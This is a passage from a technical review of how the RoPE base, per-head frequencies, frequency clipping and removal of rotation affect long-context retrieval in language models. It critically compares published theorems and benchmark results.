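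Researchers could use retrieval heads to test the bound without this complication. A detector records a hit when a head puts its largest attention weight directly on the needle, so a hit at a long distance can't come from relaying position by position. Sorting these hits by distance in models with different bases could show whether direct matches stop near the calculated limit, near the point where the slowest pairs turn by 90 degrees, or somewhere else. The published retrieval scores average over distances, so they don't show where direct matches stop.

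## What a larger base costs

A large base helps with matching because slow pairs keep a matching key's score above a random key's over long distances. But the slower a pair turns, the harder it is to determine a token's exact position from it. If query and key have length 1 in a pair, moving the key by one token changes the pair's contribution to the score by at most about θ_i. For pair 48, that is 0.001 with a base of 10,000 and 0.00005 with a base of 500,000. Separating the scores of two neighbouring tokens by 1 using this pair alone would require the product of the query and key lengths to be about 1,000 with the smaller base and 19,000 with the larger one.

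Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever the base, so some local information always remains. A larger base spreads the 64 pairs over a wider range of wavelengths, which leaves fewer of them for short and medium distances:

| Base | Pairs that turn by at least 0.1 radians (6°) per token | Pairs with wavelengths of 10 to 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 32 |
| 500,000 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 million | 10 | 19 |
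| 510 million | 8 | 15 |

Oka and colleagues describe a different cost, which is that a larger base makes a model worse at lengths beyond its training window.

### A lower and an upper bound

In *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, Feilong Liu derives a range for the base. The lower bound comes from the slowest pair. If this pair completes a full turn within the window, it has the same angle at two different distances. Feilong Liu takes its frequency as 1/b, which makes its wavelength 2πb, so the condition is

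b > L / 2π

For 128K tokens (131,072), this gives about 21,000. Using the exact frequency of pair 63 in a head with 128 coordinates raises the result to about 24,400.

Men and colleagues calculate a minimum base of 7.8 million for the same window, more than 350 times the 21,000 that follows from the condition L/2π. They require a match to raise the total score from all the pairs at every distance. The condition L/2π lets the slowest pair make a whole turn, and halfway through that turn a perfect match in that pair lowers the score by as much as it would raise it at distance zero. A base of 21,000 could therefore give every position its own angle in the slowest pair and still be far too small for matching content across the window.

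Even for telling positions apart, the condition isn't strictly necessary. When pair 63 completes a full turn, pair 62 is already 56 degrees past one, so the head's full set of angles differs from the set at position 0. In support of the condition, Feilong Liu argues that a model with a base of 10,000 can't distinguish position 0 from a position about 62,800 tokens later, where a similarity curve that fell from 1 to −1 has returned almost to 1, but that curve describes only a single pair.

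A stricter version requires the cosine in the slowest pair to stay above 0.95 over the whole window, which takes a base of about 413,000 for 128K tokens. Feilong Liu then multiplies this cosine by itself once per layer, on the assumption that small losses of alignment compound:

b ≥ L / arccos(0.95^(1/N))

Multiplying the cosines across N = 60 layers raises the minimum to about 3.2 million, but there is no reason to multiply them. RoPE affects only the attention scores, and the next layer computes new queries and keys from vectors that RoPE has not rotated, so the angles don't add up from layer to layer. Dropping the multiplication also removes the apparent conflict with Men and colleagues, who expect additional layers to extend a model's reach.

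Llama-2-7B provides a check on the depth-dependent formula, which gives a minimum base of about 72,000 for the model's 4,096-token window. The model's actual base is 10,000, and Feilong Liu classifies it as unstable but operational. Yet needle tests by Men and colleagues show that this base is enough to retrieve single needles at that length.

### Does the precision limit apply in 32-bit arithmetic?

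The upper bound comes from rounding. Feilong Liu argues that when the slowest pair turns by less than the machine epsilon per token, the computer can no longer register the step:

b < 1 / machine epsilon

The machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that a format can store. In 32-bit arithmetic it is about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which limits the base to about 8.4 million. A model with a window of 128K tokens would then need a base between 21,000 and 8.4 million, or between 3.2 million and 8.4 million if the depth formula were right. For a hypothetical model with 96 layers and a window of one million tokens, the depth formula requires a base of 32 million, which is above the limit, so Feilong Liu calls that window infeasible.

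Existing models work with bases above the limit. Llama-2-7B still found every single needle with a base of 1 billion, and the 512,000-token version of Llama-3-8B uses a base of 128 million. The same formula would limit the base to 128 for BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

The argument fails because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero than near 1, so a 32-bit number can represent a frequency of 10⁻⁸ with the same relative accuracy as a frequency of 1. Software normally computes the angle by multiplying the position by the frequency, not by adding a small step to a large number. The products for positions p and p + 1 differ by one part in p, so they stay distinct for p below about 8.4 million, whatever the base.

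Rounding errors in the angles affect the fast pairs first, because their angles become large. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the product can shift the angle of pair 1 by about 0.2 degrees near 128K tokens and 1.8 degrees near one million. In BF16, the positions themselves would be wrong, since near 100,000 the format can store only every 512th whole number. A long-context model therefore needs at least 32-bit arithmetic for its angles, largely regardless of the base.

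After the rotation, a coordinate close to 1 can't change by much less than the machine epsilon, so in 32 bits a base far above 8.4 million hides single-token steps in the slowest pair. If software stores the rotated vectors in BF16, the rounding is coarser, and with a base of 500,000 such a coordinate in pair 63 may stay the same for a few thousand tokens. This should be nearly harmless for a retrieval head, because a score difference of one ten-millionth would have no visible effect on softmax even in exact arithmetic.

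### When a comparison becomes a coin toss

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, make a more general claim. Their theorem leaves aside what the text is about and depends only on its length. As the text grows, they prove, an attention head loses two properties:

- It no longer favours nearer positions over much more distant ones.
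- It no longer ranks two keys consistently, so the key that scores higher at one position may score lower at another.

In both cases the probability of failure approaches 0.5. A score can also provably stay the same when a key moves to another position, or when a different token replaces it. A larger base makes tokens easier to tell apart but positions harder to tell apart, and no base preserves both distinctions.

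The figure of 0.5 comes from adding up many waves. Over a long enough text, every pair completes many turns, and the pairs drift out of phase. At a randomly chosen distance, the score then behaves much like a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. The difference between two keys' scores is a sum of the same waves, so it is negative about half the time, even if the right key scored much higher at distance zero.

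Current context windows are too short to reach this limit. With a base of 500,000, 15 of the 64 pairs don't complete a single turn within 128K tokens. In a head that weights all pairs equally, a perfect match at that distance gets about +3 from the slow pairs, while the total from the fast pairs varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4 to 5. The match would therefore score below an average random key at roughly a quarter of the distances near 128K. A head that relies on its 16 slowest pairs would score the match above an average random key at every distance in the window.

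How a head weights its pairs is therefore decisive, and the theorem's assumptions are weakest on this point. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) write that earlier proofs, including this one, assume particular distributions of queries and keys or a certain regularity across pairs. Two of them, Yufeng Du and Hao Peng, also worked on the paper that proved the theorem.

Retrieval heads have to find targets at any depth, so losing a preference for nearby tokens affects them little. Losing consistent ranking is more serious because it can make a head attend to an irrelevant passage instead of the needle.

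### Two requirements for one score

Wu, Du and Peng allow any fixed query and keys, with any weighting of the pairs. They compare two keys by the margin between their scores when both are m tokens from the query:

D(m) = Σ_i a_i cos(mθ_i − φ_i)

Here a_i measures how much pair i contributes to the difference between the keys, and φ_i is its starting angle. The right key is ahead at distance zero, so D(0) is positive. They define two failures:

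- Semantic reversal occurs at any distance where D(m) is negative. In their illustration, the query "country" prefers "France" to "chair" at distance zero but "chair" to "France" further away. The reversal probability is the share of distances in the window where this happens.
- Positional insensitivity occurs when |D(m+1) − D(m)| / U is below a chosen threshold ζ, where U = √(Σ a_i²). Dividing by U prevents a head from seeming more sensitive just because its vectors are long.

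Both depend on the high-frequency norm share:

r = √(Σ a_i² over the fast pairs) / √(Σ a_i² over all pairs)

A pair counts as fast if it turns often enough within the window, so a longer window makes more pairs fast. The fast pairs' contribution averages near zero over the window, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 times their norm. A high r therefore causes large fluctuations that can reverse the margin, while a low r keeps the ranking stable but leaves it almost unaffected when the keys move by one token.

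In a long window, a response of at least ζ at even one position requires

r ≥ ζ / R, with R = √(Σ_i 4 sin²(θ_i/2))

As the window grows, fewer slow pairs remain to keep the margin steady. Wu, Du and Peng prove that beyond a certain length, M_max, the margin must either reverse at more than a tolerated share of distances or fall below the sensitivity threshold everywhere. The theorem covers one comparison in one fully rotated head. It also requires the fluctuations to be close enough to a normal distribution at every window length considered, which has to be checked separately. It does not guarantee that a head works below M_max.

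The definitions in the proof determine how long such a window has to be. For a base of 500,000 and 64 pairs, R is 1.68. If even one pair still counts as slow, the proof excludes nothing unless r is above about 0.82, which corresponds to a threshold above 1.37. A head with equally weighted pairs can respond by at most 0.66, so for any threshold it could meet, the theorem excludes nothing until every pair counts as fast. If the universal constant in the proof is 1, this requires a window of at least 9 million tokens with a base of 500,000, or about 260,000 with a base of 10,000.

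Wu, Du and Peng call this form of the bound deliberately conservative, and a real head may fail much earlier. But the theorem doesn't show that the windows of current models are already too long.

Their definition of reversal also compares two keys at the same position, which can't happen in a real text. A retrieval head may have to rank a needle 30,000 tokens back above a distractor 500 tokens back. Each key's score changes with its own distance, so a head could have no semantic reversals in this sense and still score the distractor higher.

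### Forty-nine task settings

Wu, Du and Peng built a tool called RoPE Profiler to measure both weaknesses in trained models. It saves queries and keys while a model runs on an ordinary benchmark, then recalculates their attention scores at other distances without running the model again. One measure is 1 minus the average reversal probability, and the other is the average response to a one-token shift.

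They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources. In their results, reasoning tasks were vulnerable mainly to semantic reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys mainly to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.658.

"Mainly" is relative here. Because the two scores have different scales, Wu, Du and Peng rank the 49 settings on each and compare the ranks. A retrieval task counts as positionally weak if it ranks worse on the positional score than on the other, so some tasks would fall in this group even if positional insensitivity never caused an error. The profile also comes from queries and keys alone, so it doesn't show why a model gave a wrong answer.

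Llama and Qwen give conflicting results on the tasks that should be easiest to classify. Three settings require the model to retrieve the element just before or after a target, so it has to distinguish neighbours. In Llama, these settings rank between 34th and 38th for susceptibility to semantic reversal, so positional insensitivity is the greater concern, as expected. In Qwen, they rank in the top three, which would make them among the least positional tasks in the set.

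The result for retrieval with several keys is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Men and colleagues. If these tasks failed mainly because neighbouring positions look alike, a larger base should make them harder. But in the Llama-2-7B runs, accuracy on texts made up of similar needles kept rising up to a base of 1 billion. It fell at the largest base only with long random codes. Copying a long code requires keeping its characters in order, so reduced sensitivity to position could explain the drop, but there was only one run per base. The models also had further training after the change of base, which may have compensated for lost sensitivity.

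Wu, Du and Peng then used the profiles to change the models without training. They weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation in the half of the settings more prone to reversal, and strengthened the fast pairs in the other half. They made these changes only in heads that seemed to matter for the task. Accuracy improved in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen (63.3 percent), by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 of 49 for Llama (65.3 percent), by up to 25 points.

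Each gain comes from the best of several strengths, chosen on the same examples used to measure the gain. The unmodified model was not among the candidates, so the procedure favours the intervention. If five changes had no real effect and were each equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, at least one would look like an improvement about 97 percent of the time if their results were independent. In practice the results would be correlated, which lowers that probability, but apparent gains on most tasks are still weak evidence. Wu, Du and Peng call the search exploratory. Choosing the strength on one set of examples and testing it on another would measure how much of the gain is real, and trying the opposite change on each task would test whether the diagnosis helps.

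### No best base on simple languages

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, tested the trade-off in a much simpler setting. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of symbols belongs to a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings 41 to 500. They compared NoPE with RoPE at seven bases spanning 24 orders of magnitude, using five random seeds and three learning rates for each. Their measure is the length up to which a model makes no errors at all, averaged over the runs:

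| Rule | What the model has to do | NoPE | RoPE, range over the seven bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string starts with a | Use the most distant symbol | 470.5 | 146.9 to 402.9 |
| The string contains ab | Find two adjacent symbols anywhere | 92.9 | 46.1 to 61.9 |

RoPE did worse than NoPE on both rules at every base. On a third rule, that the string ends with the symbol *a*, RoPE did better at six of the seven bases. So rotation helped the model find a nearby symbol but interfered with using a distant one.

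Jerad and colleagues conclude that the best base depends on the task. Of the seven bases tested, the usual value of 10,000 was the worst for the rules about the first and last symbols, where both smaller and larger bases did better. For strings containing ab, however, a base of 10¹² was worse than 10,000.

They also tested strings of even length and strings that repeat ab, such as "ababab". No base in the usual RoPE formula gave perfect results up to 500 symbols on either rule, but a model with rotations chosen to repeat after a whole number of tokens did on both. For example, a pair of dimensions that makes exactly half a turn per token separates odd positions from even ones at any length. Changing the base can't reliably produce such rotations, because it only slows or speeds up a fixed pattern of frequencies.

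These models are tiny, and deciding whether a string starts with a certain symbol is much easier than finding a needle among thousands of similar passages. The experiment also tests lengths beyond those used in training without context extension. It supports the idea that one base can't suit every task, but it provides no number that a language model developer could use.

### Several heads can divide the work

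A theorem about one score applies to a whole model only if a single head has to match content and distinguish neighbouring positions at once, and often it doesn't have to. In the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues construct, all the keys are identical, and the query is a copy of the key rotated to line up with the previous position in a fast pair. Semantic reversal can't harm this head because it ignores content. Similarly, *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* reports that in trained models, heads that attend to fixed distances do so mostly through fast and medium pairs and very little through slow ones.

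A retrieval head can instead use slow pairs. In the sandwich example, an earlier head has already recorded in the key for "Park" that the previous word was "Dolores", so the retrieval head can find "Park" by content and doesn't need to distinguish the position of "Park" from the one before it.

A larger base does only modest harm to heads that specialise in position. R is also the largest response that any weighting of the pairs can give to a one-token shift. It falls from 1.95 with a base of 10,000 to 1.68 with 500,000 (14 percent lower) and 1.56 with 8 million (20 percent lower). Further training would let a head recover much of this loss by giving more weight to its fastest pairs.

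Position heads also have limits. Jerad and colleagues prove that a head with one rotating pair can pick out a fixed distance only up to a certain text length, because some other distance eventually gives almost the same angle. For pair 0, 710 tokens are almost exactly 113 full turns. The cosine of that angle rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a head using only this pair would give the same score to the previous token and to the one 711 places back. With a base of 500,000, pair 1 distinguishes the two tokens, because it is about 19 degrees past a full turn after 710 tokens. A head therefore needs several fast and medium pairs, and a larger base leaves it fewer medium ones.

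Du, Harris and colleagues nevertheless found in their experiments that multiple heads and layers are not enough. Long-range retrieval can still work, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct with YaRN reliably found passkeys in texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Their finding may apply to harder tasks, such as key-value lookup, where the same model mostly failed. Wu, Du and Peng draw a narrower conclusion. Their theorem doesn't cover how layers change the content of queries and keys or what later attention does with the result, and they suggest giving different heads complementary roles.

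Dividing the work is hardest when a comparison depends on both content and position. If a long text gives someone's address three times because the person has moved twice, all three passages match a question about the current address, and only their order distinguishes the right one. A retrieval head that relies on slow pairs would give the three nearly equal scores. Tokens in later passages can attend to earlier ones, so a model could mark the third address as an update before it reaches the question, but some head would then have to detect the repetition at a distance and record it.

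## Per-head frequencies, clipping and removing rotation

Standard RoPE gives every head the same frequencies, and YaRN slows the same pairs by the same factors in every head. This is a compromise if some heads match content and others track position. Researchers have tried setting the frequencies separately for each head, slowing the slowest pairs almost to a stop, and removing rotation altogether. A single base no longer fixes all the frequencies in these models, so they also show how far the base limits retrieval.

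### Learned frequencies and temperatures

*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, first studied a one-layer model with a single attention head. The input is a row of identical background tokens with one needle among them, and the model has to decide whether the needle lies inside a window of W tokens around a fixed position. With W = 32, a head with eight coordinates relied mainly on the second of its four pairs. If the base is 10,000, this pair has a wavelength of 63 tokens, so half a wave almost exactly covers the window. With wider windows, the head used slower pairs. A head that could learn its own frequencies used all four pairs and was more accurate.

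Their theoretical argument uses the average frequency of a head, weighted by how much each pair can contribute to the score:

frequency mass = Σ_i a_i θ_i

Here a_i is the share of pair i in the sum of all the products |q| · |k|. The change in the score from one token to the next is at most proportional to this mass. At the edge of the window, the score has to rise from "no" to "yes" within a few tokens, so a sharp edge requires fast pairs. A head without rotation has a mass of zero and can't solve the task.

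The upper limit on the mass is less useful. It is π/(W + 1) plus a constant, and the constant disappears only if no pair turns by more than π/(W + 1) radians per token. In standard RoPE, pair 0 turns by one radian per token, so the constant remains for any window wider than two tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that wide windows need slow pairs, although the trained heads used them. The task tests only position, since nothing else in the text resembles the needle. A retrieval head has to accept a match anywhere in the text, which corresponds to a very wide window without a nearby edge.

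The second part of the argument concerns temperature. If w is the attention weight on each token, the effective length of a head's attention is

effective length = 1 / Σ w²

A head's effective length is 1 when one token has all the attention weight and N when N tokens share it equally. Wang and colleagues prove that a retrieval head's output stays stable in a longer text if its effective length barely changes, whereas a head that averages over the whole text needs an effective length that grows with the text. In Llama-3-8B, they found a head in layer 29 that stayed at one or two tokens and a head in layer 0 that spread to a few hundred, so a single temperature can't suit both.

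AdaRoPE therefore learns the frequencies of each head, along with a factor that multiplies its scores:

factor = (1/τ) · [ln(1 + L / L_ref)]^γ

L is the text length and L_ref a reference length, below which the factor stays constant. When Wang and colleagues pretrained models with this method, one head learned γ = 0.371 and kept a small effective length, while another learned γ = 0.019 and spread its attention. In a text eight times the reference length, these exponents multiply the scores by 1.53 and 1.02, while YaRN multiplies them by 1.46 in every head.

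To extend Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, they started from YaRN's frequencies and trained only the new settings, on 100 book samples. In a second experiment they also trained the model with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights, on 600 million tokens. The table gives RULER averages:

| Method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN, weights frozen | 75.76 | 71.10 | 66.84 | 12.80 |
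| AdaRoPE, weights frozen | 82.07 | 77.86 | 70.55 | 51.87 |
| YaRN with LoRA training | 83.34 | 80.23 | 73.84 | 61.60 |
| AdaRoPE with LoRA training | 84.03 | 82.91 | 76.03 | 69.09 |

The 39-point gap at 64K probably exaggerates the benefit. *MrRoPE* reported 89.5 for untrained YaRN at that length in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so YaRN's drop to 12.80 may come from how Wang and colleagues set it up. The gains of 4 to 7 points at shorter lengths and 7.5 points at 64K after training are safer estimates of the benefit.

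They removed parts of the method in a smaller model, SmolLM 1.7B. These are its scores at 64K:

| Version | Weights frozen | With LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 11.49 | 25.06 |
| Learned frequencies shared by all heads, separate temperatures | 10.70 | 25.49 |
| Separate frequencies, YaRN's temperature | 9.97 | 28.35 |
| YaRN's frequencies, separate temperatures | 13.13 | 28.07 |
| Full AdaRoPE | 15.83 | 31.07 |

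Learning a single schedule for the whole model barely helped here, while learning separate schedules did help, at least when combined with separate temperatures. This is evidence against the idea that the right base alone would let a model use its full context. But all these scores are low, and without LoRA training the full method also reduced the model's score at 8K from 48.50 to 30.07.

Wang and colleagues then ran Wu and colleagues' detector on a model with 135 million parameters. They reset the learned settings of one head at a time and measured perplexity on long texts. Resetting most heads made no difference, but resetting the strongest retrieval head had one of the largest effects. The most noticeable changes in this head's learned settings were in its medium and fast pairs, which is surprising because the masking experiments showed that retrieval depends on slow pairs. This result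 isn't enough to overturn those experiments, because it comes from a single head in a tiny model and was judged by perplexity.

### A different base for each head

*Breaking the Stage Barrier* (Lian, Chen and colleagues) describes HARPE, a method that gives each head its own fixed base. Developers often extend a model's context window in stages, for example to 32,000, then 64,000, then 128,000 tokens, and raise the base each time. HARPE instead trains the model once, at the final length, and spreads a range of bases across the heads. In Llama-2-7B, the bases of the 32 heads range from 1 million to 4.54 million.

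A search procedure selects these bases. For any base, a matching key's score rises and falls with distance. The procedure looks for bases whose peaks lie near the troughs of those already chosen, so at a distance where one head gives a match a low score, another should give it a higher one.

Lian and colleagues trained every version except the original model on 6 billion tokens. The scores are averages over eight needle tasks:

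| Method | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K | Average over six lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of 5 million, one stage | 92.44 | 84.16 | 70.81 | 62.72 | 79.49 |
| Base raised to 5 million in three stages | 95.19 | 87.53 | 72.78 | 62.13 | 81.36 |
| YaRN | 83.88 | 64.84 | 12.69 | 0.00 | 46.93 |
| HARPE | 97.03 | 93.72 | 79.41 | 67.19 | 86.82 |

HARPE did better at every length, including 4K, so it seems to improve reliability throughout the window more than it extends the model's reach. The size of its gain depends on how well the other methods were tuned. When Lian and colleagues gave each of the three stages 2 billion tokens instead of choosing the amounts carefully, the staged model's average fell by 13.5 points to 67.83, a drop larger than HARPE's lead.

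HARPE assigns bases by head number, regardless of what each head does, so a strong retrieval head may get the smallest base or the largest. This fits the explanation that variety helps because heads can compensate for one another, as they did in Bayram's masking tests. However, HARPE's bases are also lower on average, at about 3 million. This leaves more medium-speed pairs, which could explain part of the gain.

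Every base in HARPE is below both the 7.8 million that Men and colleagues calculate as the minimum for 128K and the 5 million used in the single-stage model. If the base of each head set the limit on context length, HARPE should have done worse than the single-stage model, but it scored higher at all lengths.

### Slowing the slowest pairs almost to a stop

CoPE treats all heads alike but changes the slow end of the frequency range. Barbero and colleagues had already stopped the rotation of the slowest pairs completely, which Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, call hard clipping. CoPE reduces the frequencies gradually by multiplying each one below a starting point by

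weight = ½ · [1 + cos(π · (θ_start − θ_i) / (θ_start − θ_min))]

Li and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, using a base of 10 million and lowering the frequencies of the pairs after pair 44. Pair 44 keeps its frequency, and pair 63 does not rotate. Pair 48 turns by about 6 degrees over 64,000 tokens instead of the usual 21.

They argue that an abrupt cutoff leaves ripples in the attention score. These ripples fade only as 1/m, where m is the distance between tokens, so distant, unrelated tokens could get scores that are too high. A gradual cutoff makes the ripples fade faster. The proof assumes a continuous range of frequencies, but these heads have only 64. It also treats the low frequencies as deleted, although a pair that stops rotating still adds its query-key dot product to the score at every distance.

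All three models had 21 billion tokens of further training and used YaRN beyond 64K. HELMET is a collection of long-context tests:

| Retrieval test | Length | Ordinary RoPE | Hard clipping | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELMET recall | 64K | 97.63 | 94.38 | 97.88 |
| HELMET recall | 128K | 71.38 | 82.13 | 76.00 |
| HELMET recall | 256K | 26.13 | 36.86 | 34.00 |
| RULER needles | 128K | 91.00 | 89.33 | 94.00 |
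| RULER needles | 256K | 60.50 | 57.00 | 78.50 |
| RULER, several keys | 128K | 54.33 | 63.33 | 59.67 |
| RULER, several keys | 256K | 27.00 | 17.67 | 32.33 |

CoPE scored higher than ordinary RoPE in all seven rows, but hard clipping did best in three of them, which doesn't fit well with the warning about ripples. Slowing these pairs further probably helps beyond the training length, but it is unclear whether the cutoff needs to be gradual.

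The paper's main result is that CoPE performs almost twice as well as RoPE at 256K. Most of that gain comes from summarisation and question answering, and less than a fifth comes from recall. At 64K, the summarisation score was 11.10 with RoPE and 30.88 with CoPE, while recall hardly changed. The pairs that CoPE alters turn by less than 60 degrees over 64K tokens even in ordinary RoPE, so their angles are unlikely to have caused such a large difference. Chance differences between the training runs may explain more of it.

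The ordinary model's base of 10 million is above Men and colleagues' minimum for 128K, and YaRN slows the rotation of its slow pairs further. But its score on the test with several keys fell from 96.00 at 64K, the end of its training range, to 54.33 at 128K. A base above the minimum is evidently not enough to make retrieval reliable at lengths a model hasn't trained on.

### Clusters, sinks and partly rotated heads

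*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* uses the name RoPE-ID for the scheme mentioned earlier, which rotates only half of the coordinates, all of them quickly. The scheme follows from the paper's explanation of why models fail on long inputs, which is that rotation makes the opposing clusters of keys and queries overlap, so the first token stops working as an attention sink. The clusters appear in Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B as well as in Llama-3-8B, where a single direction explains on average over 75 percent of a cluster's spread around the origin.

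As long as the attention sink works, a matching key only has to outscore the first token. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so mostly negative scores work as well as scores that are zero for unrelated keys and high for matches.

The clusters spread out in long texts because RoPE turns each key by a different angle. The paper proves that when all the keys are multiples of one vector, this rotation shrinks the cluster's main direction by a factor between √2 and √d in the limit.

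When the attention sink fails, a retrieval head's target faces stronger competition from other tokens, and the head has nowhere harmless to put its attention when nothing matches. The sink was still working when Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads return to the first token. But the evidence that a broken sink causes the failure is correlational. In Llama-3, the sink's share of attention falls at the point where the model stops working, but unfamiliar rotation angles appear at the same point.

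The comparison of trained models helps more. The paper sets two conditions. Part of the separation between the clusters has to survive at any length, and the overlap has to reach its final level within the training window. Four models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 4,096-token texts, cover every combination. The scores are RULER averages without any temperature change:

| Model | Half the coordinates unrotated | Every rotating pair completes a turn in training | 4K | 8K | 16K |
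|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE, base 500,000 | No | No | 39.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Half RoPE | Yes | No | 43.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Fast RoPE | No | Yes | 16.04 | 7.60 | 2.37 |
| RoPE-ID | Yes | Yes | 39.15 | 29.71 | 14.29 |

Models with 3 billion parameters show the same pattern. With YaRN's temperature added, RoPE-ID scores about the same as ordinary RoPE extended with YaRN (30.83 against 30.25 at 16K for the smaller size, 42.00 against 40.14 for the larger). On LongBench's real-world tasks at 16K, RoPE-ID scored higher at the smaller size (15.80 against 14.09) and lower at the larger (17.94 against 19.63).

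Half RoPE is a counterexample to one reading of Men and colleagues' theory. The unrotated half of a head always adds at least as much to B as the rotated half can subtract, so B is never negative. Under their condition, the context should be unlimited, but the model fails completely at 8K. In Fast RoPE, no pair reaches an unfamiliar angle, but a match loses its advantage within a short distance, and the model retrieves badly even within its training window. Retrieval over long distances therefore requires both trained angles and a match that keeps its advantage as distance grows. A minimum base addresses only the second requirement.

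### Doing without rotation

Without any rotation (NoPE), B is at its maximum at every distance, and the model never meets an angle it didn't see in training. It still gets some information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the first attention layer can reconstruct positions from this restriction alone.

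Models without rotation learn position-dependent attention patterns slowly. At the start of training, all token vectors are nearly alike, so a head without rotation spreads its attention almost evenly. Gelberg and colleagues prove that the training signal for position-dependent patterns is small in every layer at this stage. RoPE makes attention scores differ by position from the first step. In their experiments, NoPE models had worse perplexity than RoPE models throughout training.

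One compromise is to remove rotation from only some layers. Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a hybrid called RNoPE-SWA, which uses RoPE in layers with a sliding window and NoPE in global layers, which attend to the whole text. Mellum 2 and Gemma 3 slow the rotation in their global layers rather than removing it. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) tests removing rotation from only some heads within a layer, in models with 376 million to 3 billion parameters.

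Gelberg and colleagues divide the training instead. Their method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes the rotation from every layer, and continues training briefly at the original length. They compared it with other methods in models with half a billion parameters. Each trained on 16 billion tokens in total, and DroPE ran without rotation for the last 2 billion. The table shows the percentage of successes in texts twice as long as those used in training:

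| Model | Several keys requested | One key among several | All values for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged or with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RNoPE-SWA | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE was best on all three tasks, and its perplexity within the original window matched the RoPE model's. The hybrid never did better than NoPE, but it was a small reimplementation by a competing team, so this result is weak evidence of how hybrids perform at full size.

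Gelberg and colleagues also converted SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. In needle tests beyond that window, the DroPE version scored 74.92, compared with 48.25 for YaRN and 29.84 for NTK-aware scaling. The comparison favours DroPE because that version had 30 to 120 billion tokens of extra training and normalised queries and keys, while the other versions had neither. For Llama-2-7B, after 20 billion tokens of extra training, they report results for question answering and summarisation instead of needle tests. DroPE averaged 26.08 on three such tasks, compared with 21.88 for NTK-aware scaling and 19.14 for YaRN.

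They also argue that rescaling RoPE without long-text training must fail, because slowing the slow pairs shifts the attention of heads that match content. In their own small model, YaRN retrieved no better than cutting the text to the original window. But slowing these pairs also brings the score of a distant match closer to its value at short range, which should help a retrieval head. The failure isn't inevitable, since the 3-billion-parameter model in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* kept most of its RULER score at four times its window with YaRN and no long-text training.

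These results show that a model can retrieve beyond its training length without a rotary base, but not that rotation was the only obstacle. DroPE still missed more than half of the targets on every task at just twice the training length. Even without rotation, softmax has to separate the right key from all the others.

### Training for retrieval at the same frequencies

The remaining approach leaves the position encoding unchanged and tries to improve retrieval. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) introduces RetMask, which finds a model's retrieval heads with Wu and colleagues' detector, using texts of up to 5,000 tokens, and masks those heads in a copy of the model. Both versions answer the same ordinary chat requests. Direct preference optimisation then trains the original model to raise the probability of its own answers relative to those of the masked copy.

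The retrieval heads thus determine which answers count as bad, but the training isn't confined to them. The requests average only 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the model sees no long texts during this stage. As a control, Ma and Okazaki masked the same number of randomly chosen other heads. The table gives HELMET averages:

| Model | Length | Before training | Other heads masked | RetMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
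| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8K | 56.03 | 56.45 | 58.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128K | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 53.20 | 53.02 | 53.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 128K | 44.73 | 45.48 | 45.62 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8K | 43.73 | 42.91 | 45.51 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 64K | 25.00 | 23.18 | 25.59 |

RetMask improved every model at these lengths, by at most 2.3 points. In Llama, masking other heads instead produced roughly a third of RetMask's gain at 128K. In Qwen3 at 128K, another control, masking heads chosen at random from the whole model, scored 45.86, slightly above RetMask. Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker effect in Qwen3 to its retrieval ability being spread over more heads.

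Scores on the individual tasks help show what was limiting Llama. Its recall score at 128K was already 95.13 before training and rose only to 95.44. Position therefore wasn't preventing it from finding simple targets, even though its base of 500,000 is far below Men and colleagues' minimum (its slow pairs are rescaled). The clearest gains were in reordering passages by relevance (13.73 to 18.16) and writing answers with citations (3.09 to 5.25), which both require a model to find several passages and use them together. Better training can evidently improve that without any change to RoPE, though the citation score is still very low.

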